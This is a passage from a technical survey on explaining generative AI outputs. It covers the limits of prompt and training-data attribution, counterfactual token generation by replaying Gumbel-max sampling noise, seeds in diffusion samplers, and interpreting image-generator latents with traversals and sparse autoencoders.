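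The theorem does not directly cover Shapley values over prompt sentences. The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) states it for continuous inputs and extends it only to discrete inputs that take more than a few values, and a prompt sentence takes only two, present or absent. Leave-one-out also falls outside the theorem because it is not complete, as its two zeros in the museum example show. Even without the theorem, the three prompts with identical Shapley values of 0.45 show that those scores cannot be used to tell what happens when a sentence is removed. As before, deleting the sentence and running the model tests whether the answer survives without it.

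*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with computer-checked proofs, identifies another limit of scores. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, so no ranking of all the features can be faithful to each model and also stay the same across them. The check confirms that the proofs are valid, but doesn't show how often their assumptions hold for language models.

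*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity being predicted. For example, if one sensor records a signal plus background noise and another records only the noise, a good model subtracts the second recording from the first, even though the second contains no information about the signal by itself. A non-zero score for the second sensor is an error if a scientist wants to know where the signal is, but correct if an engineer wants to know what the model depends on.

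### What happens between the prompt and the output

Even a correct attribution can fit several accounts of what the network did. Suppose the prompt reads "The war ended in 1918. The treaty came a year later", and the model gives 1919 as the date of the treaty. Deleting either sentence makes 1919 much less likely, so both get high attribution scores. The network may have represented 1918 and added one, or it may have recognised the Treaty of Versailles from the two sentences and recalled its date from training, without arithmetic. High influence scores for training articles about Versailles would not show which of these happened, because the same articles could have taught the model to recognise the war, to recall the date or both.

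A better change to the prompt would be to replace 1918 with 1931. If the model then answers 1932, it probably did not simply recall the answer. But that answer would not show whether the model worked out the year at the word "later" or only at the end of the prompt. It also would not show whether the model represents 1931 as a quantity or as a string of digits.

In the notation of the previous section, prompt attribution describes how x depends on c, and training-data attribution describes how the training data shaped G. Neither describes the representation h. Someone could know v(S) exactly for every subset S of the prompt and still not know which activations carried the year 1918 or whether later layers used them.

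## Explaining why sampling gave this output and not another

A program draws each token at random, so the same prompt can lead the model to describe a sign as red in one run and white in the next. Someone who asks why the model wrote "red" may want to know why "red" was probable, which depends on the prompt, the training data and the activations. Or they may want to know why the program drew "red" in this run, which also depends on the random numbers.

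### Can a probability explain an improbable event?

"Red" had only a 30% chance, and philosophers of science disagree about whether a probability that low can explain anything. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), held that an explanation must show that the event was to be expected, so a statistical explanation must make the event highly probable. On this view, one could explain why the model named some colour, but not why it named red. Nor could one explain almost any chatbot answer as a whole, since an answer of just twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 1%.

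Wesley Salmon argued in the early 1970s that a high probability is neither sufficient nor necessary to explain an outcome. Someone who takes vitamin C for a cold will very probably recover within a week, but so will someone who doesn't, so the vitamin doesn't explain the recovery. Untreated syphilis does explain a case of paresis, a disease of the brain, although only a minority of untreated patients develop it. For Salmon, a factor helps explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability. The word "painted" raised the probability of "red" from 0.03 to 0.30 in the earlier example, so it would count as part of an explanation.

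Peter Railton (1978) started from radioactive decay. He used the physical theory of the process to derive the exact chance, however small, that a nucleus decays within a given time, then added that this nucleus did decay. The equivalent for the sign would be a full account of how the network arrived at a probability of 0.30 for "red", followed by a note that "red" was sampled.

One objection to this account is that, with a different final note, it would explain "white" equally well. Salmon accepted this consequence. David Lewis (1986) concluded that one can explain why a chance event happened, but not why it happened rather than the alternative. For the decay of a nucleus, there may be nothing more to know. But a language model's random numbers normally come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes them from a starting number called the seed. Given the seed, "red" was certain,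 and the deduction x = G(c, u) meets even Hempel's standard.

*Explainable Generative AI* recommends explaining the range of possible outputs instead of a single one. This is reasonable when the sampling noise wasn't recorded, but a record of the noise makes it possible to give an exact causal account of the single output.

### The Gumbel-max method

One way to draw a token is to give every token i its own random number g_i = −log(−log r_i), where r_i is uniform between 0 and 1, and choose the token with the largest

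log p_i + g_i

The numbers g_i follow the Gumbel distribution, for which P(g ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, include a proof that this method selects each token with exactly its probability p_i. Write y_i = log p_i + g_i. Then P(y_j ≤ x) = exp(−p_j e^(−x)), and the density of y_i at x is p_i e^(−x) exp(−p_i e^(−x)). Token i wins if every other y_j is below y_i, so

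P(i wins) = ∫ p_i e^(−x) exp(−p_i e^(−x)) · Π_{j≠i} exp(−p_j e^(−x)) dx = ∫ p_i e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)) dx

The second step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting z = e^(−x) turns the integral into p_i ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) dz, which equals p_i.

The method separates what the network computed (p) from the chance involved (g), so one can change p and keep g. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an edit to the prompt changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

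| Token | p | g | log p + g | New p | log new p + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.411 | 0.7 | −0.257 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.004 | 0.2 | −0.409 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2.003 | 0.1 | −2.003 |

In the original run, the program draws the second token, although the first was twice as probable, because the noise put the second ahead by 0.407. The edit moves the log-odds between the two by 0.560 in favour of the first token, which exceeds that lead, so the program now draws the first token. This supports the claim that this particular run would have given the first token with the edited prompt, which the probabilities alone could not have shown.

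### The answer depends on the sampler

Inverse-CDF sampling is another standard way to draw a token. The program divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, then draws a uniform random number u and picks the token whose segment contains it. With u = 0.75 and the original probabilities, it picks the second token, whose segment runs from 0.6 to 0.9. After the edit, that segment runs from 0.7 to 0.9, so the program still picks the second token, even though the same edit changed the output under Gumbel-max.

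Even the order of the tokens on the line matters. If the third token comes ahead of the second, u = 0.75 still selects the second token before the edit, because that token covers 0.7 to 1. After the edit, the third token covers 0.7 to 0.8, so u = 0.75 selects it instead. So the counterfactual output can be any of the three tokens, depending on the sampler, even though any given token is equally likely under all these samplers.

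Oberst and Sontag show in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) that no amount of data can distinguish between such mechanisms. They wanted to know whether a patient who died in hospital would have lived under a different treatment. In one example, an intervention leaves the probability of the observed outcome at 0.25 and lowers another's from 0.30 to 0.25. Under one ordering of the outcomes, inverse-CDF sampling can nevertheless switch from the observed outcome to the one that became less likely.

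To exclude such cases they propose a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred under probabilities p, then outcome j can replace it under new probabilities p′ only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

Gumbel-max sampling satisfies this condition. Outcome i beat j with the original noise, so with the same noise j can overtake i only if log p_j rises more than log p_i does. In the table, the first token's probability was multiplied by 7/6 and the second's by 2/3, so stability allows the switch but doesn't require it.

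Ravfogel and colleagues give a further argument for Gumbel noise. They assume that a choice among more than two options always goes to the one with the largest sum of a fixed score and independent noise, drawn from the same distribution for every option. If the resulting probabilities follow the softmax formula, the noise must be Gumbel. They acknowledge that this assumption rests on precedent in the theory of human choice. The case for stability isn't conclusive either. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, cite later work by Haugh and Singal, who found that stability can permit counterfactuals it was designed to exclude and that its use must be justified for each application.

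These arguments matter more for the hospital than for a language model, because an investigator with access can read the code of the model's sampler, while nobody can look up the mechanism that determines whether a patient lives. An explanation of a particular run should use the mechanism that ran, even if it is an inverse-CDF sampler with odd counterfactuals. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, implements Gumbel-max.

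### What a recorded seed settles

A log of the prompt, model version, settings, sampler and seed is enough to replay the draw of "red", but it doesn't explain why the network gave "red" a probability of 0.30. A noise value of 1.2 for "red" has nothing to do with signs or paint. The settings belong with the network's part of the explanation. Ravfogel and colleagues treat top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, as part of the deterministic computation before the draw.

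Reusing a seed doesn't always reproduce the noise used to sample each token. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and then continues its answer. To find out how the answer would have continued if the model had said "purple", one can replace "blue" and let the model carry on from there. But if the program restarts with the same seed, the random numbers that chose the first word of the original answer now choose the word after "purple". They avoid this by saving the random number generator's state at every position. This takes a few integers per position, while saving the noise itself would take one number for every token in the vocabulary.

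If nobody recorded the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer possible values with a procedure called hindsight Gumbel sampling. At each position in the text, it draws the observed token's value of log p + g, which must be the highest, from a Gumbel distribution. It then draws values for the other tokens in the vocabulary from Gumbel distributions truncated at that value. Subtracting log p from each value leaves noise that would have produced the observed text.

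The result is a distribution of possible counterfactuals. In the three-token example, suppose one knows only that the second token came up. Under Gumbel-max, the probability that token i wins both before and after the edit is

1 / Σ_j max(p_j / p_i, p′_j / p′_i)

For the second token this is 1 / (3.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.2. Dividing by its original probability of 0.3 gives a two-thirds chance that the second token would have come up again. The chance is about 30% for the first token and 3% for the third. Given the noise recorded in the table, the result is definitely the first token, even though the second was more likely based on these chances.

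### Replaying the noise in language models

Ravfogel and colleagues used replayed noise to look for side effects of changes inside a model. Their changes to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b included activation steering, instruction fine-tuning, and MEMIT, which rewrites a stored fact. They gave the original model the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and let it generate up to 25 more tokens. Then they inferred the noise behind each continuation and replayed it in the changed model. With fresh noise, the two continuations would have differed anyway, so they could not have distinguished side effects from differences due to sampling.

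MEMIT changed the texts least. After an edit that moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, or koalas from Australia to New Zealand, the unrelated continuations still differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10 to 15%. This figure overstates how much the edit changed the model's probabilities, because one different token changes the context for all the later ones. But it does show that a user would notice changes in unrelated text.

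A second test used 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. With the noise replayed, the edited model named Rome in 54.6% of them and still named Paris in the other 45.4%. Other details changed too, such as the founder and date, which went from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. Because the original sentences all named Paris, their inferred noise tends to favour Paris. The edited model might name Paris less often with fresh noise, so the 45.4% is not a failure rate for new text.

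Chatzi and colleagues changed the text instead of the model. Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure and ends up alone. When they renamed her Maeve and kept the same sampling noise, the story began the same way but ended with her lost love returning. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the story's last few words. The name therefore influenced the plot in this run, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from the story.

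They also tested Llama and Ministral-8B-Instruct by replacing single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, twice per answer. At every setting they tried, continuations stayed closer to the originals with replayed noise than with fresh noise. In a separate test on Llama, replaying the noise with inverse-CDF sampling also kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did, but not as close as Gumbel-max did.

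In another experiment, Llama generated fictional census records for 114 people. The median income was the same for men and women. When Chatzi and colleagues switched each person's sex and replayed the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The average change in income is firmer evidence of bias than the number of people whose income changes. Every correct sampler draws from the same probabilities, so the average doesn't depend on which sampler is used, whereas the number of people does, as the three-token example shows.

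Corvelo Benz and colleagues apply the same idea to comparisons between models. Two identical copies of a model can get different scores on a test if each draws its own noise, but they give identical answers if they share it. For different models that tend to succeed on the same questions under the same noise, sharing it reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on three benchmarks, sharing noise cut the number of samples needed for the comparison by up to 75%.

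*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) uses recovered noise to write improved versions of students' essays that stay close to the originals. The method multiplies the noise by a factor β, and a larger β keeps the new text closer to the student's. The recovered noise describes how the model could have produced the original essay, but it explains nothing about that essay, because a student wrote it.

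### Starting noise in image generators

A diffusion model starts from an array of noise, and some samplers also add new noise on the way. In the notation used earlier, with ε̂ for the estimated noise and ẑ₀ for the forecast of the finished array, one step of a common family of samplers is

z_{t−1} = α_{t−1} ẑ₀ + √(σ²_{t−1} − η_t²) ε̂ + η_t n_t

where n_t is fresh noise and η_t sets its amount. With η_t = 0 at every step, as in the deterministic form of DDIM, a sampler that Song, Meng and Ermon introduced in 2020, the prompt and the starting array fix the picture. With η_t above zero, an exact replay also needs every n_t. A seed can stand in for all of these numbers, but only if the program draws them in the same order.

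Run 517 of the prompt "capital letter a" gave a dark green letter. An investigator can add "on a white page" to the prompt, keep the noise the same, and see whether the letter is still green. If it turns black, the added words were enough to change the colour in that run. But Hertz and colleagues, who developed the image-editing method Prompt-to-Prompt in 2022, found that a small change to a prompt often transforms the whole picture even with the seed fixed, so the new colour may be a by-product of a new layout.

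Unlike total counts, repeating the comparison over many seeds can also show which individual letters changed colour. If the word "garden" raises the number of green letters in a thousand runs from 30 to 100, it may have turned 70 other letters green and left the original 30 alone, or it may have changed the colour of all 30 and turned 100 others green. Running the same thousand seeds with both prompts shows which of these happened for that sampler.

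Another sampler could pair the noise with pictures differently. Suppose the output is a single number x that follows a bell curve around 0 for the original prompt and around 1 for the edited prompt. Two generators each draw noise u from a bell curve around 0, and both compute x = u for the original prompt. For the edited prompt, the first computes x = 1 + u and the second computes x = 1 − u. Both produce the right distributions, but when u = 0.5, the first gives 1.5 for the edited prompt and the second gives 0.5.

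The denoiser's activations in run 517 depend on the starting array, so a probe might detect the green early in the run. But without that array, a full account of how the denoiser responds to the prompt would explain only why about 3% of letters come out green. In the language model, the activations at "painted" are the same whether the next word is "red" or "white". Someone who understood them completely could derive only the probabilities, 0.30 and 0.25, and would still need the noise to explain why this sign was red.

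## Explaining the latent representations of image generators

Anyone with the recorded prompt, seed and sampler can recreate the dark green letter from run 517, but can't tell from them which numbers inside the generator represented the colour. To interpret these numbers, researchers mainly either change one and see how the picture changes, or collect the pictures in which it is large and look for what they have in common. The two methods don't always give the same answer.

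### Latent traversal

The simplest case is an autoencoder, whose decoder G turns a code z into a picture. In a latent traversal, an experimenter takes one code, holds every coordinate except z_i fixed, and decodes the picture for a series of values of z_i, such as

z_i = −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 3

If a face changes from a frown to a smile across the five pictures, the obvious description is that z_i controls the smile.

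The range of a traversal comes from the distribution p(z) that the designers chose. If each coordinate follows a standard bell curve, z_i lies beyond ±3 in only 0.27% of codes, so a row of pictures from −3 to 3 covers nearly all the values z_i takes when the autoencoder generates images. But about 87% of codes have z_i between −1.5 and 1.5, so a change that appears only in the outermost pictures applies to few codes. A traversal also starts from a single code, and changing the same coordinate may have a different effect on another face.

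Researchers soon ran similar experiments on activations. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau and colleagues looked for units in a generator's layers that were active wherever the picture showed a particular kind of object, such as a tree, then switched them off to see whether those objects disappeared. In 2022, Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed editing the activations of a diffusion model's denoiser at its narrowest point, a space now called h-space. Their denoiser was a U-Net, which shrinks the array through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry information past the middle.

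He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, describe how such an edit enters the sampler. In the notation used earlier, a deterministic step with a shift Δh to the activations h becomes

z_{t−1} = α_{t−1} ẑ₀(h + Δh) + σ_{t−1} ε̂(h)

The shift changes the predicted final image, ẑ₀, but not the noise estimate in the second term. When He and colleagues scaled a learned "smile" shift from −2 to 2, the smile grew, but the person's identity, hairstyle and gender also changed.

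### From a row of pictures to a sentence

A person can describe a few traversals by eye, but not thousands. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, to describe them.

Their method first perturbs a latent variable and decodes the results. For autoencoders it uses the five values above. For diffusion models, z_i is a direction in the latent space instead of a coordinate, and the perturbed code is

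z̃ = z + γ [G(z + z_i) − G(z)]

with five increasing values of γ, where G is now the diffusion decoder.

It then turns the assumptions built into the generator into a prompt. For example, β-TCVAE is an autoencoder whose training penalises statistical dependence between coordinates, which Zhu and colleagues write as

p(z_i | z_j = a) = p(z_i | z_j = b) for all j ≠ i

A language model translates the formula using a lookup table, in which the equals sign becomes "same" and the condition on z_j becomes "other variations". The resulting prompt states that two rows of pictures show the same pattern of change despite other variations. The program produces the second row by moving a different coordinate and then repeating the traversal. If the hair gets lighter in only one row, the describer can discount that change.

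Other generators need different prompts. For CSVAE, an autoencoder with two groups of coordinates, the prompt states that a coordinate's pattern should stay the same when coordinates in the other group change, but should vary when other coordinates in its own group change. If a group corresponds to a property such as smiling, the prompt includes the property's name.

The β-TCVAE formula concerns how often values of z_i and z_j occur together, but the prompt translated from it adds an assumption about what z_i does to the picture. Suppose the brightness of a picture is the product z₁z₂. The two coordinates can be independent, yet raising z₁ brightens the picture when z₂ is positive and darkens it when z₂ is negative. A describer that relies on the prompt would look for a common pattern that doesn't exist.

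Every prompt ends by asking for the pattern in one sentence, or for the words "No clear explanation" if there is none. The program samples n descriptions r₁, …, r_n and compares each pair by cosine similarity, which is near 1 for texts that closely resemble each other. The score of one description and the certainty of the whole set are

s_i = 1/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} sim(r_i, r_j)

s̄ = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} sim(r_i, r_j)

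If s̄ is at least 0.2617, the program returns the description with the highest s_i. Otherwise, it returns "No clear explanation". Suppose three descriptions have similarities of 0.8 between the first and second, 0.3 between the first and third, and 0.4 between the second and third. Their scores s_i are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.35, and the certainty s̄ is 0.5, so the program returns the second description.

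Human annotators labelled a variable as interpretable if at least two of three could see a clear pattern, and Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold that best reproduced these labels. They fitted it on all the datasets together, so the experiments don't show how well it would work on a new dataset.

The datasets were celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ), animal faces (AFHQ), churches (LSUN-Church) and two synthetic collections of simple shapes (3DShapes and dSprites). The baselines were three 2024 models without the method: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhu and colleagues used five measures to compare the descriptions with sentences written by the annotators. One of these, BLEU, scores two texts from 0 to 100 by counting the short runs of words they share. The table gives BLEU scores for GPT-4o, with and without the parts of the method. DDPM is a diffusion model that takes no prompt.

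| Generator and data | GPT-4o alone | Method without assumptions | Method without certainty check | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, animal faces | 3.08 | 2.14 | 16.12 | 25.91 |
| Stable Diffusion, celebrity faces | 5.79 | 5.87 | 15.01 | 18.50 |
| β-TCVAE, dSprites | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.16 | 12.55 |
| CSVAE with named properties, 3DShapes | 10.97 | 19.28 | 16.73 | 25.71 |

In the first three rows, nearly all of the gain comes from the assumptions. The certainty check lowers the score in the third row but contributes more in the fourth. The full method beat the plain model in nearly every comparison, but BLEU fell from 4.69 to 4.02 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Stable Diffusion's faces.

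These scores measure agreement with people who were given the same pictures and prompts as the models. If a prompt mentions two rows with a common pattern, both the annotator and the model are likely to write about them. Part of the increase may therefore come from a shared hint or shared wording, and the experiments can't separate this from a better account of the variable.

### When descriptions agree

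The certainty score measures how consistent the describer's answers are. This filters out random mistakes, since ten random guesses will rarely match, but a describer that makes the same mistake ten times still gets a certainty of 1.

Some mistakes are likely to repeat. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4o could not identify intricate facial features, positions and orientations. Yet one explanation, that a white shape rotates 90 degrees clockwise with each picture, passed the threshold with a certainty of 0.39.

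Another problem is that the prompts name the property. For Stable Diffusion with the property "rabbit", the accepted description, with a certainty of 0.62, was of an animal whose features change from those of a cat to those of a rabbit-like creature. Every sample came from a prompt that contained the word "rabbit", so the samples may agree as much because of the prompt as because of the pictures. One could test this by running the same pictures with a wrong property, such as "fox", and checking whether the animal in the descriptions becomes a fox.

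A more general test of a description is whether it can be used to predict which pictures activate a feature. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, applied this test to features in vision encoders, which analyse pictures instead of generating them. They gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra the pictures that activated each feature most and had it describe the feature. The model then predicted, from the description alone, which of two similar new pictures activated the feature more strongly. It was right 59 to 74% of the time across four datasets and two encoders, compared with 50% for guessing. A wrong description would do badly on this test even if the model gave the same description every time.

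Features are hard to explain partly because the pictures that activate them most can be almost the same for different features. Gu and colleagues give the example of two features that are active in the same regions, one for the presence of a pattern and the other for its density. To tell such features apart, they raise and lower each one and decode the result into a picture. With examples of both high and low activation, the evaluator was right 68 to 77% of the time. Adding the decoded pictures improved this in seven of eight settings, but by no more than 1.8 percentage points. Even with this evidence, the meaning of many features remained partly unclear.

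### How representations change over denoising time

A diffusion model computes new activations at every denoising step, so an explanation that is right for the first step may be wrong for the last. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) tracks how the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 change, using separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the first, middle and last of 50 steps. At the narrowest point of the U-Net, the activations form an 8 × 8 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. The SAE reconstructs what one block adds at each position from 10 or 20 features in a learned dictionary of 5,120.

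To name the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and had vision software outline the objects in them. They named a feature after an object if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object's outline. Some features covered the whole picture and seemed to reflect its style. Others were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed, and may be by-products of forcing the SAE to use a fixed number of features.

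The named features can be used to predict where each object in a prompt will appear. At each position, a program averages the word vectors of the names attached to the most active features, and marks the position as "church" if the average is close enough to the vector for that word. After the first step, the model's forecast of the picture shows nothing recognisable. Yet on 5,000 new prompts, the predictions from that step overlapped with the objects in the finished pictures with an intersection over union of about 0.26, which for two regions of equal size means that about 41% of each overlaps the other.

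It makes sense that the layout can appear so early, because the first pass through the denoiser already depends on the starting noise as well as the prompt. Some of the overlap could also come from common compositions, since skies are usually at the top of a picture and portrait subjects in the middle. Activations from a different picture would be a useful control, as they were for the verbalizer of Yamamoto and colleagues.

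By the middle step the predictions were almost as good as at the end, though the features kept becoming more specific. At the last step, the predicted area for a church left out its doors and windows, probably because other features now covered them. In the verbalizer experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a different denoiser, layout was also readable early and colour later, so this order isn't unique to one model.

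Prediction alone doesn't show that the features affect the picture, so Tinaz and colleagues also changed them. To move an object into one quarter of the picture, they altered the activation a(p) at each position p:

a′(p) = a(p) + β_p Σ_c f_c inside the quarter

a′(p) = a(p) − Σ_c f_c outside it

Here f_c is the direction of feature c, the sum covers the features named after the object, and β_p sets the strength. For style, they added one feature everywhere, such as the one most active in cartoons, paintings or beach scenes. They counted a style edit as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP score for the style's name. CLIP is a model that scores how well pictures match texts.

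| Stage of the edit | Object in the intended quarter | Picture closer to the style | Mean change in CLIP similarity | Perceptual distance from the unedited picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

By chance, the object would be in the right quarter 25% of the time. Early edits could therefore move objects, while middle and final edits mostly could not. Style edits worked best at the middle stage. Early ones rearranged the whole scene without reliably giving it the style, and final ones changed little beyond texture. The 78% success rate for the final stage overstates how well those edits worked, because even a tiny increase in similarity counts as a success, and an arbitrary change might produce such an increase about half the time.

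The strength of the object edits also differed between stages, with β set to 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Stronger edits in the middle might have moved more objects, although the edits used there were already strong enough to distort pictures, and one meant to move a book instead turned a teacup into a second book. This supports the view that the layout was largely settled by the middle stage, while the identity of an object at a given place could still change.

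A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one in this network. The picture may stay the same because the model doesn't use the feature, or because the same information reached the output by another path. Skip connections carry information around the edited block, and at each step the sampler also runs the denoiser a second time, with an empty prompt and without the edit.

### Features with chosen names

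The features in these experiments got their names after training, so nothing guaranteed that any of them would correspond to smiling. He and colleagues begin with the concept instead. After training an SAE on the activations at the bottleneck, they learn a linear map from the sparse code s to a shift that produces the concept:

Δh = W s + b

Training adjusts W and b to increase the CLIP similarity between the edited picture and a description such as "smiling", with a penalty for changing the picture too much. The features with the largest weights in W are considered "aligned" with the concept. Each feature is tested by amplifying its contribution to the shift while leaving out the other features.

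They also propose a measure of how selective an edit is, the editing precision ratio. Classifiers score each picture for the target attribute and for L other attributes before and after the edit, and the ratio is

EPR = mean |change in target| / mean |change in other attributes|

For smiling, the best feature reached 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five image-editing methods. Encoding and rebuilding a picture without editing it gave 0.68, because reconstruction itself changes the scores. Each attribute was tested on only 32 pictures, and the standard deviation for smiling was 2.32.

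For "big nose", the same method had the highest ratio, but it was only 1.06. An edit with a ratio of 1 changes the target no more than the average unrelated attribute, so this feature is hardly specific to noses. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ratio also doesn't show whether an edit enlarges or shrinks noses.

Since CLIP supervised the alignment, the method selects features by how well they push pictures towards what CLIP classifies as a smile. This links the features to the concept, which unsupervised SAEs don't do, but only through the effects of an edit. He and colleagues tested separately whether the same features are active in pictures of people who are already smiling.

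### Following one feature through the network

Tinaz and colleagues trained a new SAE for each step, so feature 1,722 at the first step may be unrelated to feature 1,722 at the last. They matched features across steps by comparing the features' names. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) instead train one dictionary of 10,240 features for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. A small adapter for each block adjusts that block's activations before they enter the shared encoder, and a separate module adds a correction for the denoising step to the encoder's output.

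The shared dictionary explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 51% for four separate SAEs. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the separate SAEs ran in their original setting, with a single denoising step. In both cases, the features don't capture a large part of what the blocks compute.

Lei and Yao used one dictionary across blocks, so they could track how the features for an object shifted between blocks during a run. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, features in an early block were active at the start and then faded, while features in a late block grew stronger. In the early block, the overlap between the five leading features at a given step and those at the first step fell from 0.75 to 0.49. So no single block or feature represented "horse" for the whole run. However, the training includes a term that pulls the blocks' average codes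 together, so the dictionary's consistency across blocks is partly imposed by the training.

One feature ranked among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses and was active on the animal's body, so it seems to represent something like a four-legged shape. Suppressing the features for a horse or a motorcycle sometimes produced a person in its place, often with the outline of the original object. When Lei and Yao removed a green truck, green remained in the background. These results suggest that the model handles shape, colour and kind of object partly separately, and show why suppressing a "horse feature" can affect more than horses.

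Lei and Yao suppressed the features linked to nudity in 139 cases where a detector had found exposed body parts. Afterwards the detector flagged only one picture, for a bare foot. Styles were harder to remove. Raising the number of suppressed features per block from 10 to 50 weakened styles such as cyberpunk without eliminating them, probably because lighting and colour are spread over many features and across the whole picture.

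Which features were selected also depended on the pictures used to select them. With the same prompts but different random seeds, the top ten features for an object overlapped by 0.525 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, which is about seven features in common. With different prompts, the overlap was 0.81. A list of features for "horse" from a single run would therefore be unreliable, so Lei and Yao average over several seeds.

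### An inventory of what a generator draws

Features can also describe a generator as a whole. One picture of a garden without a bird feeder isn't enough to show that the model has trouble with bird feeders. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel et al., 2025) looked for concepts that generators have trouble with by comparing 10,000 captioned pictures from the web with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky made from the same captions.

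Their SAE has 32,000 features, which the paper treats as concepts, and it reads the finished pictures through a vision encoder called DINOv2. For each concept k, they compare its mean activation in real pictures, r_k, with its mean activation in generated ones, g_k:

δ_k = 1 / (1 + exp(r_k − g_k))

A value of 0.5 means the two are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ_k is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Either label requires a difference in activation of more than ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The measure therefore depends on how strongly a concept appears as well as how often.

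The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while wood textures, palm trees and dark shadows under animals were exaggerated. All four models had trouble with plain white documents, even when the caption specified them, but only Kandinsky tended to leave out pans. The δ_k values for the two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82. Their correlations with PixArt and Kandinsky were between 0.4 and 0.5, so some gaps are specific to one model and others are shared by several. Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to show larger discrepancies.

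The inventory can reveal patterns that no one thought to look for, but only among concepts that DINOv2 and the SAE can distinguish. A good match can also be a bad sign, because in some of the pairs with almost no difference, the generator appeared to have copied a template from its training data.

Since the SAE never receives the generator's own activations, these results describe the distribution of outputs but do not identify its cause. Kandinsky might fail to represent pans at all, or it might represent them at an early step and lose them later. Distinguishing these cases would require an SAE trained on Kandinsky's activations, like the SAEs of Tinaz and colleagues.

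### Changing smiles and representing smiling

Papers on latent variables often go from "changing this variable changes smiles" to "this variable represents smiling". The second claim also implies that the variable's value tracks smiling in unedited images, and that it tracks smiling itself rather than something that tends to accompany it.

A small example shows how the first can be true and the second misleading. Suppose a decoder has two independent coordinates that follow the standard bell curve, and a face's scores for smiling and youth are

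smile = 0.8 z₁ + 0.6 z₂

youth = 0.6 z₁ − 0.8 z₂

Raising z₁ by 1 increases the smile by 0.8, but z₁ accounts for only 64% of the variance in smiling, so two faces with the same z₁ can have quite different smiles. The smile and youth scores are uncorrelated, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, but the traversal also makes the face younger, which could be mistaken for evidence that the generator associates smiling with youth. Adding 0.8 to z₁ and 0.6 to z₂ increases the smile by 1 without changing youth. The entanglement comes from the choice of coordinate, and many models have no uniquely correct set of coordinates.

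He and colleagues' results contain a real case of the same gap. Using the single feature most closely aligned with smiling, a simple classifier could tell smiling from unsmiling faces with only 67% accuracy, where chance is 50%. With the top 16 features, accuracy rose to 99% for smiling and was between 82% and 94% for the other four concepts. Adding features had the opposite effect on editing, making the edits less selective. So the best feature for producing a smile was a poor indicator of one, and the information about smiling was spread over several features.

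Tinaz and colleagues found a feature at the first denoising step that activated most strongly on cartoon-like pictures. Adding it at that stage rearranged the scene but did not reliably turn the picture into a cartoon. The feature may predict the style without controlling it, or it may represent a kind of composition that is common in cartoons.

An entangled edit still shows that the variable changes the smile, but it is weaker evidence that the variable represents smiling. If hair and identity change too, the variable could represent any of these attributes, or a type of portrait in which they occur together. However, some accompanying changes are part of the concept. A real smile raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so a measure that counts narrower eyes as a side effect would penalise a variable for representing smiles correctly. Whether an edit counts as entangled therefore depends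 on which attributes the researcher chose to treat as side effects.

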